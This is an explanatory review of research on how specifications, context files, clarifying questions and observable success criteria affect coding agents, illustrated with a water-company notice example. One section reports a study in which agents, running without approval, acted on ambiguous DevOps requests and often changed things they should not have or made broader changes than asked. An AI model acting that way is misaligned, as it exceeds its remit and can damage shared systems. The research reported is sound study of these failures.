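*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long Codex took to redo 124 small changes from 10 repositories, with and without the context file. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (29%), and the median amount of text the agent generated fell by 17%. The researchers looked through 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt, but they didn't test whether the code was correct.

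This seems to contradict the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. Khatri suggests the results differ because the two groups used different agents, but Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and it took more steps with a context file. The tasks may explain more of the difference. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and only context files that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions. The two studies also measured different things. In Lulla and colleagues' study, the median run read and wrote about 1% more tokens in total with the file, though the mean fell by 10%.

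Khatri found one case where the reason for the saving is fairly clear. A repository's context file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times when it could look the warning up. Average time fell from 45 minutes to about 34. The pattern comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the main analysis, but it makes sense because, without the warning, the agent could discover that the tests were slow only by running them.

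### Information that isn't in the code

Written information may help mainly when the agent can't recover it from the code. Gloaguen and colleagues tested part of this idea by deleting all other documentation from the repositories. The generated context files, which had been useless or slightly harmful, then raised success by an average of 2.7%. Before the deletion, these files seem to have repeated what the agent could already read elsewhere.

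*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) reports a similar result for code. On 70 tasks that required changes to several files, giving the model an outline of the surrounding code, in addition to the code it had to edit, didn't improve its success rate. The model made single attempts and didn't have to find where to make the changes, so outlines may still help with that.

Better descriptions of the task itself made a much bigger difference. When Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the original SWE-bench bug reports with fuller, standardised ones, success rates without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 30.3% to 46.9% for a smaller Qwen model. The new descriptions set out the expected behaviour, which the models couldn't infer from the faulty code.

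An older paper, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), supports the same conclusion. For this benchmark, people added written requirements, and often function names, to descriptions of programming problems. Without these additions, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Part of the fall was due to the scoring, because the tests required particular names and failed working solutions that used others. But names can be real requirements. If the water company's mailing program is in another repository, the agent has no way to know what name that program uses to call the address function.

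The largest test of supplied specifications is *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.8 formal specifications for 500 SWE-bench tasks. A formal specification is written in a logical language that lets a program prove whether code meets it for every permitted input. The share of tasks passing the benchmark's tests rose from 85.0% to about 95%. Telling the model only which functions to change raised the share to 88.2%, so some of the gain came from that information. When the model had to write its own formal specification, it did no better than without one.

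With a structured specification in plain English, 97.8% of solutions passed the same tests. Those tests missed many errors, so Ma and colleagues had other models search for inputs on which each solution behaved differently from the correct one. Under this stricter check, 58.2% of solutions written without a specification passed, compared with 80.0% of those written with the English one. The English specification left many errors that the tests missed, but it raised the pass rate on the stricter check by 22 points, so the researchers' conclusion that an informal specification "confers none of the improvement that a formal one does" is too harsh. Part of this gain, too, came from showing the model where to work. When the model was given the location but had to write its own English specification, 64.6% of solutions passed.

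In all of these experiments, whoever wrote the fuller description could consult the correct solution. The instructions for the bug reports and formal specifications prohibited revealing it, but a writer who has seen the solution knows which details matter. An employee writing to an agent has no finished function to consult and may not know about Mill Court's second pipe. The gains are therefore closer to the most a specification could add than to what an ordinary one adds.

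### Is the specification the real program?

If a good enough specification lets an agent write the code, perhaps the code matters less than the specification. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, makes this case with a demonstration. A language model wrote a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent. Claude Code turned it into a working program, and that program then implemented the same specification again. If s is the specification and F(s, A) is the program that agent A writes from it, then:

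agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)  and  agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Compiler writers have long used a similar test, in which a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) translates its own source code. Monperrus argues that developers should review and preserve the specification and treat the code as something they can regenerate. Otherwise, an error in the specification would recur in every new version of the code.

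The demonstration is small. Monperrus checked both programs by hand, and reports that earlier or smaller models failed. A coding agent is also a familiar kind of program, so the models probably relied on defaults for a lot that the 926-word specification left out. Monperrus acknowledges that it is an open question whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 words or more. The company StrongDM has published a specification of about 34,900 words, without the code, for others to build from.

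Two programs can also meet the same specification but behave differently. The specification for the address function doesn't mention the order of the list. Suppose the first version happens to sort it by street, and the people delivering the notices come to rely on that. A regenerated version could return the same 23 addresses in a random order and pass every check, even though the order has become a requirement that only the old code meets.

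Monperrus suggests giving the specification to two engineers or two models and comparing what they build. Differences show where the specification is ambiguous. The comparison could expose the missing sort order, unless both choose the same default.

### What a specification costs

Many programmers think long specifications take more time than they save. Most of the practitioners studied by Agarwal and colleagues used them selectively, often skipping them for small changes, bug fixes and one-off scripts. One team found in a comparison that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that the code had improved.

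Reading specifications also takes time. Agents can draft pages of requirements in minutes, and most of the tool users the researchers interviewed read them only partly or had another agent review them. That defeats much of the purpose, since a person who skims requirement 2 won't notice that it is wrong. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes an extremely thorough project, with 14 rounds of refining the specification and 17 of checking the code against it. These led to 201 fixes before a person ran the program. Without a comparison, it's hard to tell how many of those problems a few ordinary test runs would have caught.

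An article published by O'Reilly argues that skipping the specification also creates work, because someone then has to inspect each result, explain what is wrong and inspect the next one. The article recommends the approach that takes the least total effort, which depends on the task. Exploring an idea may need only a few limits, while a routine data task benefits from detailed requirements and automatic checks.

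The same reasoning works for a single requirement. It is worth including if

p × c > w

where p is the chance that the agent gets the matter wrong without it, c is the cost of finding and fixing the mistake later, and w is the cost of writing, reading and maintaining the requirement. Suppose the rule about two supply pipes takes 5 minutes, the agent has a 50% chance of missing it, and sorting out the mistaken notices takes three hours. The expected saving is 90 minutes. A rule about naming variables may take only a minute, but if the agent already follows the style of the surrounding code, it saves almost nothing.

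Vibe coding makes sense when c is low. If the company's online map shows the closed street in an ugly colour, somebody will see it immediately and can ask for another. But a wrong address list looks just like a right one, so the mistake may go unnoticed until a resident has no water.

Specifications also need maintenance, which is easy to overlook. Agarwal and colleagues used a model to examine a sample of specifications from 266 active repositories, and they estimate that 78% contain details of how to build the software, such as the names of functions and files. Developers often change these details without changing what the program does, which leaves the specification out of date. An agent that later reads both the code and the specification may follow the outdated specification. The O'Reilly article therefore recommends deleting most of the build plan once the code and tests exist, and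 keeping what the code can't express well, such as the reasons behind a rule. For the address function, the company could discard the task list and keep a sentence explaining why Mill Court doesn't get a notice.

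## Is it better to state everything at the start or let the model ask?

An employee who doesn't know about Mill Court's second pipe can't write a rule for it, but an agent that reads the address table might notice the pipe and ask whether those tenants should get a notice. Researchers call it clarification when a model asks about missing or ambiguous requirements. Clarification can fill gaps that the person didn't know about, but it takes up their time and works only if the model notices the gap, asks a useful question and uses the answer.

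### A hundred freelance jobs

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested clarification on 100 tasks based on real software jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each client had paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client. It had the complete requirements but answered only what the coding agent asked, and a supervisor model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked, but it had to finish asking before it wrote any code, and then it worked alone. A task counted as passed only if the software passed every acceptance test, which is a program that runs the software to check a requirement.

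For two of the models, the researchers also tried the same tasks with no client to ask, and with the complete requirements supplied at the start:

| | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

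Asking closed 62% of the gap in tasks passed for Luna and 52% for Flash. The share of tasks passed is much lower than the share of requirements met because each task had about five requirements and the model had to meet all of them to pass. If Luna met each of five requirements 82.7% of the time and its misses were independent, it would pass about 39% of tasks. It passed 49%, probably because its misses were concentrated in the harder tasks.

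Asking didn't close the whole gap, partly because agents stopped too soon. When they finished asking, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the missing requirements on average, depending on the model. The agents had to infer the rest from partial answers and the files they had.

After asking questions, the nine models tested passed between 39% (GLM-5.3 Flash) and 67% (GPT-6 Astra) of tasks. Luna, given complete requirements, scored eight points higher than Astra did after asking, although Luna cost about 10 cents per task in the main test and Astra cost $5.39. The difference could be chance, but it suggests that a good specification can make up for using a much cheaper model.

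These results seem to favour stating everything at the start, but the clients in these jobs hadn't done so. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to compile the complete requirements from the original requests and recorded conversations between the real clients and their freelancers, so human freelancers had already helped to bring out many of them. Where requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69% of them appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. For a client who has only just posted a job, the more relevant comparison is between 6% and 49%.

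The simulated client was also easier to work with than most real ones because it was always available and had every answer written down. Even so, the supervisor sent back 561 of its 4,418 draft replies, and slightly more than half of the returned drafts were wrong. An employee answering from memory has no supervisor to catch such mistakes.

### When the agent misunderstands the answer

Li and colleagues tested what each agent had understood by quizzing it on the requirements in a separate run, so that the questions couldn't help it write the code. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the model. They gave incomplete answers another 2.4% to 14.9% of the time.

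Quiz answers predicted fairly well whether the code would work. When an agent described a requirement correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with only 34% to 68% when the description was wrong. So it makes sense to have an agent restate the requirements before it starts, and to read the restatement.

Restating doesn't catch every mistake, because for 6% to 8% of requirements, the agent gave a correct description and then wrote code that failed. In one task, Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should return empty results. But its code began by converting whatever it received into a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared. The mistake resembles the one with `all()` in the address function, and asking the client more questions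 wouldn't have prevented it.

### Asking before the work or during it

When the researchers let agents ask questions as they arose, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also did worse on the quiz, even though they had more opportunities to ask. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. An agent that knows it can ask later may also ask less carefully at the start.

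Earlier research found a similar problem in ordinary chats. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each one into pieces. One maths problem asked how long it would take to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the first message asked only how long until Jay was ready for the snowball fight. Later messages gave how many snowballs he could make per hour, the target of 60 and how fast the snowballs melted.

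They compared three ways of giving the same information to 15 models:

- the original instruction in one message
- all the pieces together, as a list in one message
- the pieces one at a time, with the model replying after each

Giving the pieces one at a time lowered the average score by 39%. The list scored 95% as well as the original, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

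The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model in each format, which let them separate a model's ability from its consistency. If S is the set of scores from the repeated runs, then:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

When instructions came in pieces, the models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. Aptitude, which is how well a model does on a good run, fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between a good run and a bad one, rose by 112%. For the same instruction, good and bad runs were about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. Setting the temperature to zero didn't solve this.

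The models often proposed a full answer too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on that answer when new information arrived. According to the 2026 conference version, the scoring favoured the split instructions because a model that gave several answers got credit for its best one. The drop might otherwise have been larger.

Repeating the requirements at the end recovered only part of the performance lost by giving them in pieces. GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instructions, 59.1 when they were split across messages, and 76.6 when the user also restated everything in a final message. It may not have recovered fully because its earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation.

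This experiment doesn't show that questions are harmful, because nobody told the models that more information was coming, and they often answered without waiting for it. In the Upwork tasks, the agents had to finish asking before they could write any code. The most likely explanation for both results is that models have trouble abandoning work they based on an early guess.

### Do newer models still get lost?

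Newer models still lose accuracy, though somewhat less. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% in a 2026 retest by Laban's team. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in September with two more recent models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 when instructions came in pieces and Grok 4.5's fell by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. These drops are in points, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%.

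They also tested whether the models' own replies were part of the cause. In finished conversations, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but spoiled 15% of the successes. Some of these changes might have happened on any second attempt. The average score rose by only 0.027, roughly a seventh of the average loss, and on coding tasks it fell. A model's earlier replies can therefore both mislead it and contain useful work.

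Looking up information doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every search method tested gave worse average results when the question came in pieces. Training may help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance on maths problems, though the smallest model got worse at problems stated all at once.

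### Do agents notice what is missing?

The agents in the Upwork tasks had instructions to ask about anything important that was unclear. Without such instructions, models have often started work without asking. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 bug reports, leaving out important details, and gave six models either the full or the shortened version. The models almost never asked a question unless the prompt mentioned that they could.

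The researchers then tried prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The mildest told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success. A good agent would ask about most of the shortened reports and few of the full ones:

| | Mild prompt: asked about shortened reports | Mild prompt: asked about full reports | Strong prompt: asked about shortened reports | Strong prompt: asked about full reports |
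|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, both Claude Sonnet models got better at telling shortened reports from full ones. They asked about most of the shortened reports, but Sonnet 3.5 also asked about more than a third of the full ones. Llama asked about nearly every report when encouraged, and Qwen never asked. When the researchers required the models to ask questions, success on the shortened reports rose by up to 74% in relative terms. So the models could use answers, but most were poor at judging when they needed them.

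All six models are now old, and the shortened reports had bigger gaps than many real ones. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 163 real requests in their original wording. One request described how importing a tab-separated file wrongly removed spaces, but didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay the same. The agents couldn't ask a user, so they had to work out such requirements from the request and the code. They completed an average of 31.5% of the tasks, and missing an implicit requirement was the main cause of failure in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the setup. The researchers drew the implicit requirements partly from the original developers' solutions, so a few may reflect one developer's preference.

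Once an agent asks a question, follow-up questions can help a lot. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed details from programming problems and scored the questions that 11 agents asked. The best agent, GPT5-Coder, identified 66% of the missing technical details in its first reply and recovered 95% by the end of the conversation.

### What agents do when they guess

A wrong guess is more serious when an agent can delete files or change a live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) studied this with 69 routine jobs in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting services. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a shared system.

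The researchers tested five combinations of agent and model, all set to work without asking for approval. The agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs. In 56% to 68% of those runs, they changed something they shouldn't have or made a broader change than the job required, which amounts to 27% to 46% of all runs. Four of the five combinations used smaller OpenAI or Anthropic models instead of the companies' strongest ones, so these rates may be too high for the best agents.

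Performance fell most when the target was unclear. When the request named one specific target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase that could refer to several things, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. Uncertainty about the action mattered less, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Naming the target is therefore probably the most useful thing a person can do, although agents that acted still went wrong in nearly a third of those runs.

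The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). The model and the software around it had more influence. DeepSeek-V4 asked a question in only 1.7% of runs. A small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program but in 10.5% when another program ran it, perhaps because Codex gives the model a clearer way to ask.

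### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of misreading a request, and correcting the mistake would take two hours. The expected loss is 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes. If the agent asks a question that takes the user five minutes to read and answer, and the answer prevents the mistake, this saves 31 minutes on average.

Answers don't always prevent mistakes, so a question is worth asking if

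p × c × r > q

where p is the chance of a misreading, c is the cost of correcting it, r is the chance that the answer prevents it, and q is the cost of the question. If the agent misuses one answer in ten, r is 0.9 and the expected saving before subtracting the five minutes falls from 36 minutes to about 32. Setting r back to 1, the five-minute question still pays if the chance of a two-hour mistake is above about 4%.

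This is almost the same calculation as deciding whether to write down a requirement, except that a question can reveal a requirement the person hadn't thought of. If the company's agent asks what to do about addresses with two supply pipes, the employee can ask an engineer, even without knowing that Mill Court has two.

The rule also shows why agents should be more cautious with shared systems. A 1% chance of losing a database that would take 80 hours to rebuild is an expected loss of 48 minutes, so it is worth spending five minutes to confirm which database the person means, even if the agent is almost certain.

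Estimating p is the hard part. The employee could ask for several short plans and see whether they differ on Mill Court. If three out of ten include a notice to its tenants and the rest don't, the matter needs a question. But if all ten agree, they may share the same wrong default.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained a small model to estimate the value of a question directly. From the same point in a conversation, they ran the task several times with the question and several times without it, and compared the average results:

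value of the question = average result after asking − average result without it

The system asks a question only when the predicted value of asking is above zero, which is different from asking whatever would reveal the most about the user. For example, if an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking when the traveller needs to arrive helps it choose, while asking about favourite airlines only tells it something new about the traveller. The trained model had the best average score in all ten tests, beating the next-best method by 13.2 percentage points on one set of travel tasks. It isn't clear how much a stronger model would gain.

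### The cost of too many questions

The value of each question depends on what the agent would have done without asking it. If the agent has only a 2% chance of making a two-hour mistake, a five-minute question saves 2.4 minutes on average but takes five. Ten such questions would waste 26 minutes, and an employee who has answered nine may not read the tenth carefully. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that people approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Many of those requests are presumably harmless, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" may miss a harmful one.

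Agents can avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking, and averaged 4.0 questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and averaged 6.0, but the answers it received contained only slightly more new information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know. The water company's agent can find out from the table which addresses have two pipes, but only the company can decide whether those homes should get a notice.

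Waiting for answers also delays the work. If an agent asks one question at 10:00 and another at 11:00, and the employee answers each an hour later, the job takes two hours longer even though answering takes only ten minutes. Asking both questions at the start avoids one of those waits.

### A draft instead of a question

Sometimes showing the person a draft is quicker than asking them questions. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong tone for the notice, but the employee would see the mistake immediately and could correct it in three minutes. The expected loss is less than a minute, so it makes no sense to spend five minutes answering questions about tone. A draft can also help people discover what they want when they have never thought about the matter, which a question may not do.

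A draft works less well when its mistakes are hard to see. An employee could read a list of several hundred addresses without noticing that Mill Court shouldn't be there. The agent would do better to show how it plans to treat a few unusual cases, such as a building with two pipes and an address with no recorded pipe. The employee can check these in a minute, before the agent writes the function.

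None of these experiments directly compares drafts with questions. The research on split instructions suggests that drafts carry a risk, because a rejected draft stays in the conversation and can influence later answers. After correcting a draft, the employee can ask the model to list all the requirements so far, then check the list and paste it into a new chat. According to The Decoder, Laban's team recommends doing this when a conversation goes wrong.

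## What makes a success criterion observable, and does stating it help?

An employee who pastes a list of requirements into a new chat still has to decide whether the draft meets them. They can check "at most 120 words" in seconds, but two people can disagree at length about whether the draft is "clear and friendly".

A success criterion is observable if people can check it by looking at the output, measuring it or running it, and reach the same verdict. A simple test is to have two people who haven't seen the chat independently judge whether the output meets the criterion. If they often disagree, the criterion needs rewording.

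Because the checkers see only the output, this test excludes instructions about method. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "run the linter" (a program that checks code for style errors and likely mistakes). The instruction is clear, but the finished files don't show whether a coding agent followed it. "The linter reports no errors" is observable, since anyone can run the linter. Similarly, "take the hours only from the signed-off schedule" becomes observable as "the hours match the signed-off schedule" if the checkers have the schedule.

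Giving graders the right reference can matter more than elaborate wording. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), language models graded answers using either a full rubric or only the official answer. Their agreement was almost the same, at 0.880 with the rubric and 0.888 with the official answer, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.466 on questions with no rubric, but those were a separate group, so the comparison isn't clean.

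### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two colleagues each judge whether 100 drafts are friendly. Each says yes to half of them, and they agree on 80. That sounds good, but they would have agreed on about 50 by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The result is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

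Now suppose the two checkers judge whether the drafts are polite. Each says yes to 90 of the 100, and they agree on 82. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0, even though they agreed more often than before. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how often each checker says yes.

Observable criteria are apparently not easy to recognise either. For example, Voria and colleagues had two small language models label instructions as observable or not, and the models agreed 76.1% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.52 if each model called half of the instructions observable, but only 0.36 if each called three quarters of them observable.

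### From tests to preferences

There are several kinds of check, and they fail in different ways:

| Kind of check | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Executable test | The function returns exactly the 23 listed addresses. | Cases that aren't on the test map, such as an address with no recorded pipe |
| Measurement | The notice has at most 120 words. | Whether the words are true or useful |
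| Rubric item | The notice says what to do before 9:00. | How well it says it, and anything that isn't in the rubric |
| Overall preference | This notice is better than that one. | The reason, and whether either notice is good enough |

Checks lower in the table can cover more of what people care about, but checkers usually agree on them less, as the disagreements over logos showed.

*FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science problems, shows the same trade-off. Some of its questions have a number or short expression as the answer, which makes grading easy but limits what kinds of questions are possible. The more open-ended research questions have ten-point rubrics, with items such as "Writes the following equation X", and an answer needs seven points to count as a success.

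A rubric can consist entirely of observable items and still let through a useless output. A blank page, for example, has fewer than 120 words, gives no reason for the work and prints no wrong phone number. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, avoids this problem by requiring something to be present in at least one criterion of every rubric. In 39 of its tasks, the rubric requires every item in a set and also forbids any others. The address function also needs both requirements, because without "no other home should", it could return every address in town and pass.

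### Rewriting "clear and friendly"

The company's employees are poor judges of whether the notice is clear, because they already know when the water goes off. Residents can settle it. The employee could show the notice to ten residents who haven't heard about the closure, take it away after a minute, and apply these criteria:

- Clear: at least nine can say which day the water goes off, when it goes off and comes back, and one thing to do before 9:00.
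- Friendly: asked whether the notice sounds considerate, neutral or rude, at least seven say considerate and nobody says rude.

Two colleagues who mark the answers now only have to compare them with a key, so they should nearly always agree. Friendliness is still a matter of opinion, but now the residents judge it, and the employee has decided beforehand how to count their opinions.

Ten readers is a small sample, though. If a fifth of all residents would misread the notice, at least nine of the ten test readers would still get it right about 38% of the time. With 40 readers and the same 90% bar, such a notice would pass about 8% of the time. The larger test may be worth the trouble for a template the company will reuse at every closure.

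The employee can also include the questions in the prompt and ask for a notice that lets a resident answer all of them. The model can't test the notice on residents, but it can make sure the notice contains the answers.

### How many real instructions can a program check?

Voria and colleagues tried to turn developers' instructions into automatic checks. They collected 621 distinct versions of context files from public repositories and 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while those versions were in effect.

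A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and classed 44% of them as explicit, concrete enough to act on, and observable in the files an agent leaves behind. The true share is probably lower, since a person who checked a sample found 28%.

For each of the 6,552 instructions in that 44%, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, each with one commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. They accepted at least one script for 62.9% of the instructions overall, 75.6% of those about configuration, and 48.5% of those about security.

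When a researcher read 94 of the accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) checked what the instruction said. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 45% of the instructions got a faithful script. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. For instance, a script might require the variable name `closed_pipes` because the instruction gave it as an example of clear naming. People who write rubrics from a model answer can make the same mistake. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing rubrics, shows a language model an expert's answer but tells it that other good answers should also pass.

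Only 2,053 of the accepted scripts had a relevant commit to check. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time.

Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate had to be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other, and Voria and colleagues conclude that compliance is closer to all-or-nothing than gradual.

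But faulty scripts could produce the same pattern. A script that requires `closed_pipes` will fail nearly every commit, and one that passes a commit by default unless it finds a violation may pass nearly all of them. More commits wouldn't correct either fault. The split is probably real, but less sharp than it appears in the figures.

The study also has no comparison with agents that didn't get the instructions. An agent that followed a naming rule every time might have done so without being told, so the compliance figures can't show whether stating a criterion helps.

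### Tests supplied before the code

Experiments can show whether stating a success criterion helps, and the simplest ones add tests to the prompt. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui gave five small models 148 hard programming tasks in *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025). The models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks on the first attempt when given only the description, and 37.2% to 54.7% when the prompt also included all the tests.

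The researchers scored the code with the same tests they had shown the models, so some programs may have worked only on those cases. But when the researchers showed the models only half of the tests, the models still solved 29.1% to 42.6% of the tasks, which required code that passed the hidden half too.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, avoided this problem by scoring programs only on inputs that the prompt hadn't shown. They also compared prompts that gave example inputs and their correct answers with prompts that gave only the inputs. On 378 fairly simple Python tasks, adding the answers raised the pass rate by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. On 175 competition problems, adding them made no clear difference, perhaps because the hard part of those problems is finding a method rather than understanding the request.

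They then tested whether models can learn a rule from examples. "Remove duplicates from a list" could mean keeping the items in their original order or sorting them. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, one version of the prompt gave the answer 3, 1, 2 and the other gave 1, 2, 3. Across 120 such pairs of prompts, the five models wrote the right program for both versions only 11.1% to 65.8% of the time. When the prompt stated the rule in words, the two best models got both versions right every time.

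The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, followed one rule in each pair 95.6% of the time and the other 70.3%. The rule it followed more often was usually the one it chose without any examples. So examples worked least well when the model's default was wrong, which is when the person most needed them. All five models are small enough to download and run, and the newer ones ran with reasoning switched off, so the strongest models may do better.

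This is a reason to state the address function's rule as well as test it. A test map that includes Mill Court but leaves it off the expected list implies that homes with a second, open pipe shouldn't get a notice, but the sentence "leave out any address that still has an open supply pipe" is a more reliable way to tell the model.

A test that is good at catching mistakes isn't necessarily good at preventing them. Liang and colleagues compared sets of three tests that caught 92.3% of faulty programs with sets that caught 62.0%. Using the better sets in the prompt changed the pass rate by only −0.6 to +1.1 points.

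### Telling an agent to test its own work

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test, then enough code to pass it, and then tidies the code. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), systems based on this method built 20 web applications. Accuracy rose from about 68% to between 85% and 92% with Claude Sonnet, but didn't consistently improve with Qwen3.5. These systems also ran the tests and reported failures to the agent. The same team's survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), points out that comparing runs with and without tests can't separate the value of the information in the tests from the value of extra attempts and feedback.

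Merely telling an agent to write tests first can backfire. In *TDAD* (2026), an agent using a 30-billion-parameter model broke 6.08% of previously passing tests with ordinary instructions and 9.94% with the test-first instruction. When it also got a map showing which existing tests its changes might affect, it broke 1.82%. It fixed about the same number of bugs in all three conditions. At least for a model of that size, naming the tests that had to keep passing helped more than prescribing a procedure.

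Tests that the agent invents don't add much either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2, when asked to write tests, did so in 93.2% of tasks where it otherwise hadn't. Its success rate stayed about the same, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −2.8 to +2.8 points. Like a specification that an agent writes for itself, such tests contain no new information about what the person wants.

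Tests that a model writes after the code can also give false reassurance. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that they tend to confirm the interpretation of the task already built into the code. If an agent writes code that treats one closed pipe as enough to cut off a building, it may then write a test that checks that Mill Court gets a notice, and the code will pass even if that assumption is wrong.

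### Rubrics supplied before the text

The evidence on text is less direct. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), the researchers had responses revised to satisfy a rubric written by a language model, then scored them with an expert's rubric. Of the three models they tried as rubric writers, only Opus 5 wrote rubrics that led to significant gains in scores on the expert's rubric.

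Changes that made responses worse carried over from the expert's rubric to the generated ones much more than improvements did. Responses altered to fail the expert's rubric also failed 40% to 65% of the generated rubrics' criteria that they had previously met. So a rubric may work quite well for recognising poor work without being much use as a guide to better work, which is similar to what Liang and colleagues found with tests.

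One reason may be that a generated rubric mostly lists things a capable model would do anyway, whereas the formatting checks in *GDPval* came from observed failures. A more direct experiment would be to give a model the same brief with and without a rubric, and have readers who had seen neither version judge the results.

### Rewarding people for originality or quality

The person using the model also needs to know the criterion. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered randomised trials that tested this. In the first, 200 people each wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 each wrote a product pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini as they liked. The researchers promised half of the participants a bonus for originality and the rest a bonus for technical quality.

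Originality is observable only across a set, because one pitch alone doesn't show how much it resembles the others. The researchers used seven models to score how similar each text was to the rest of its group. Among people using AI, the pitches written for the originality bonus were significantly more varied on six of the seven measures. The stories differed in the same direction, but not statistically significantly. In both trials, AI-assisted writing remained less varied than unassisted writing on most measures.

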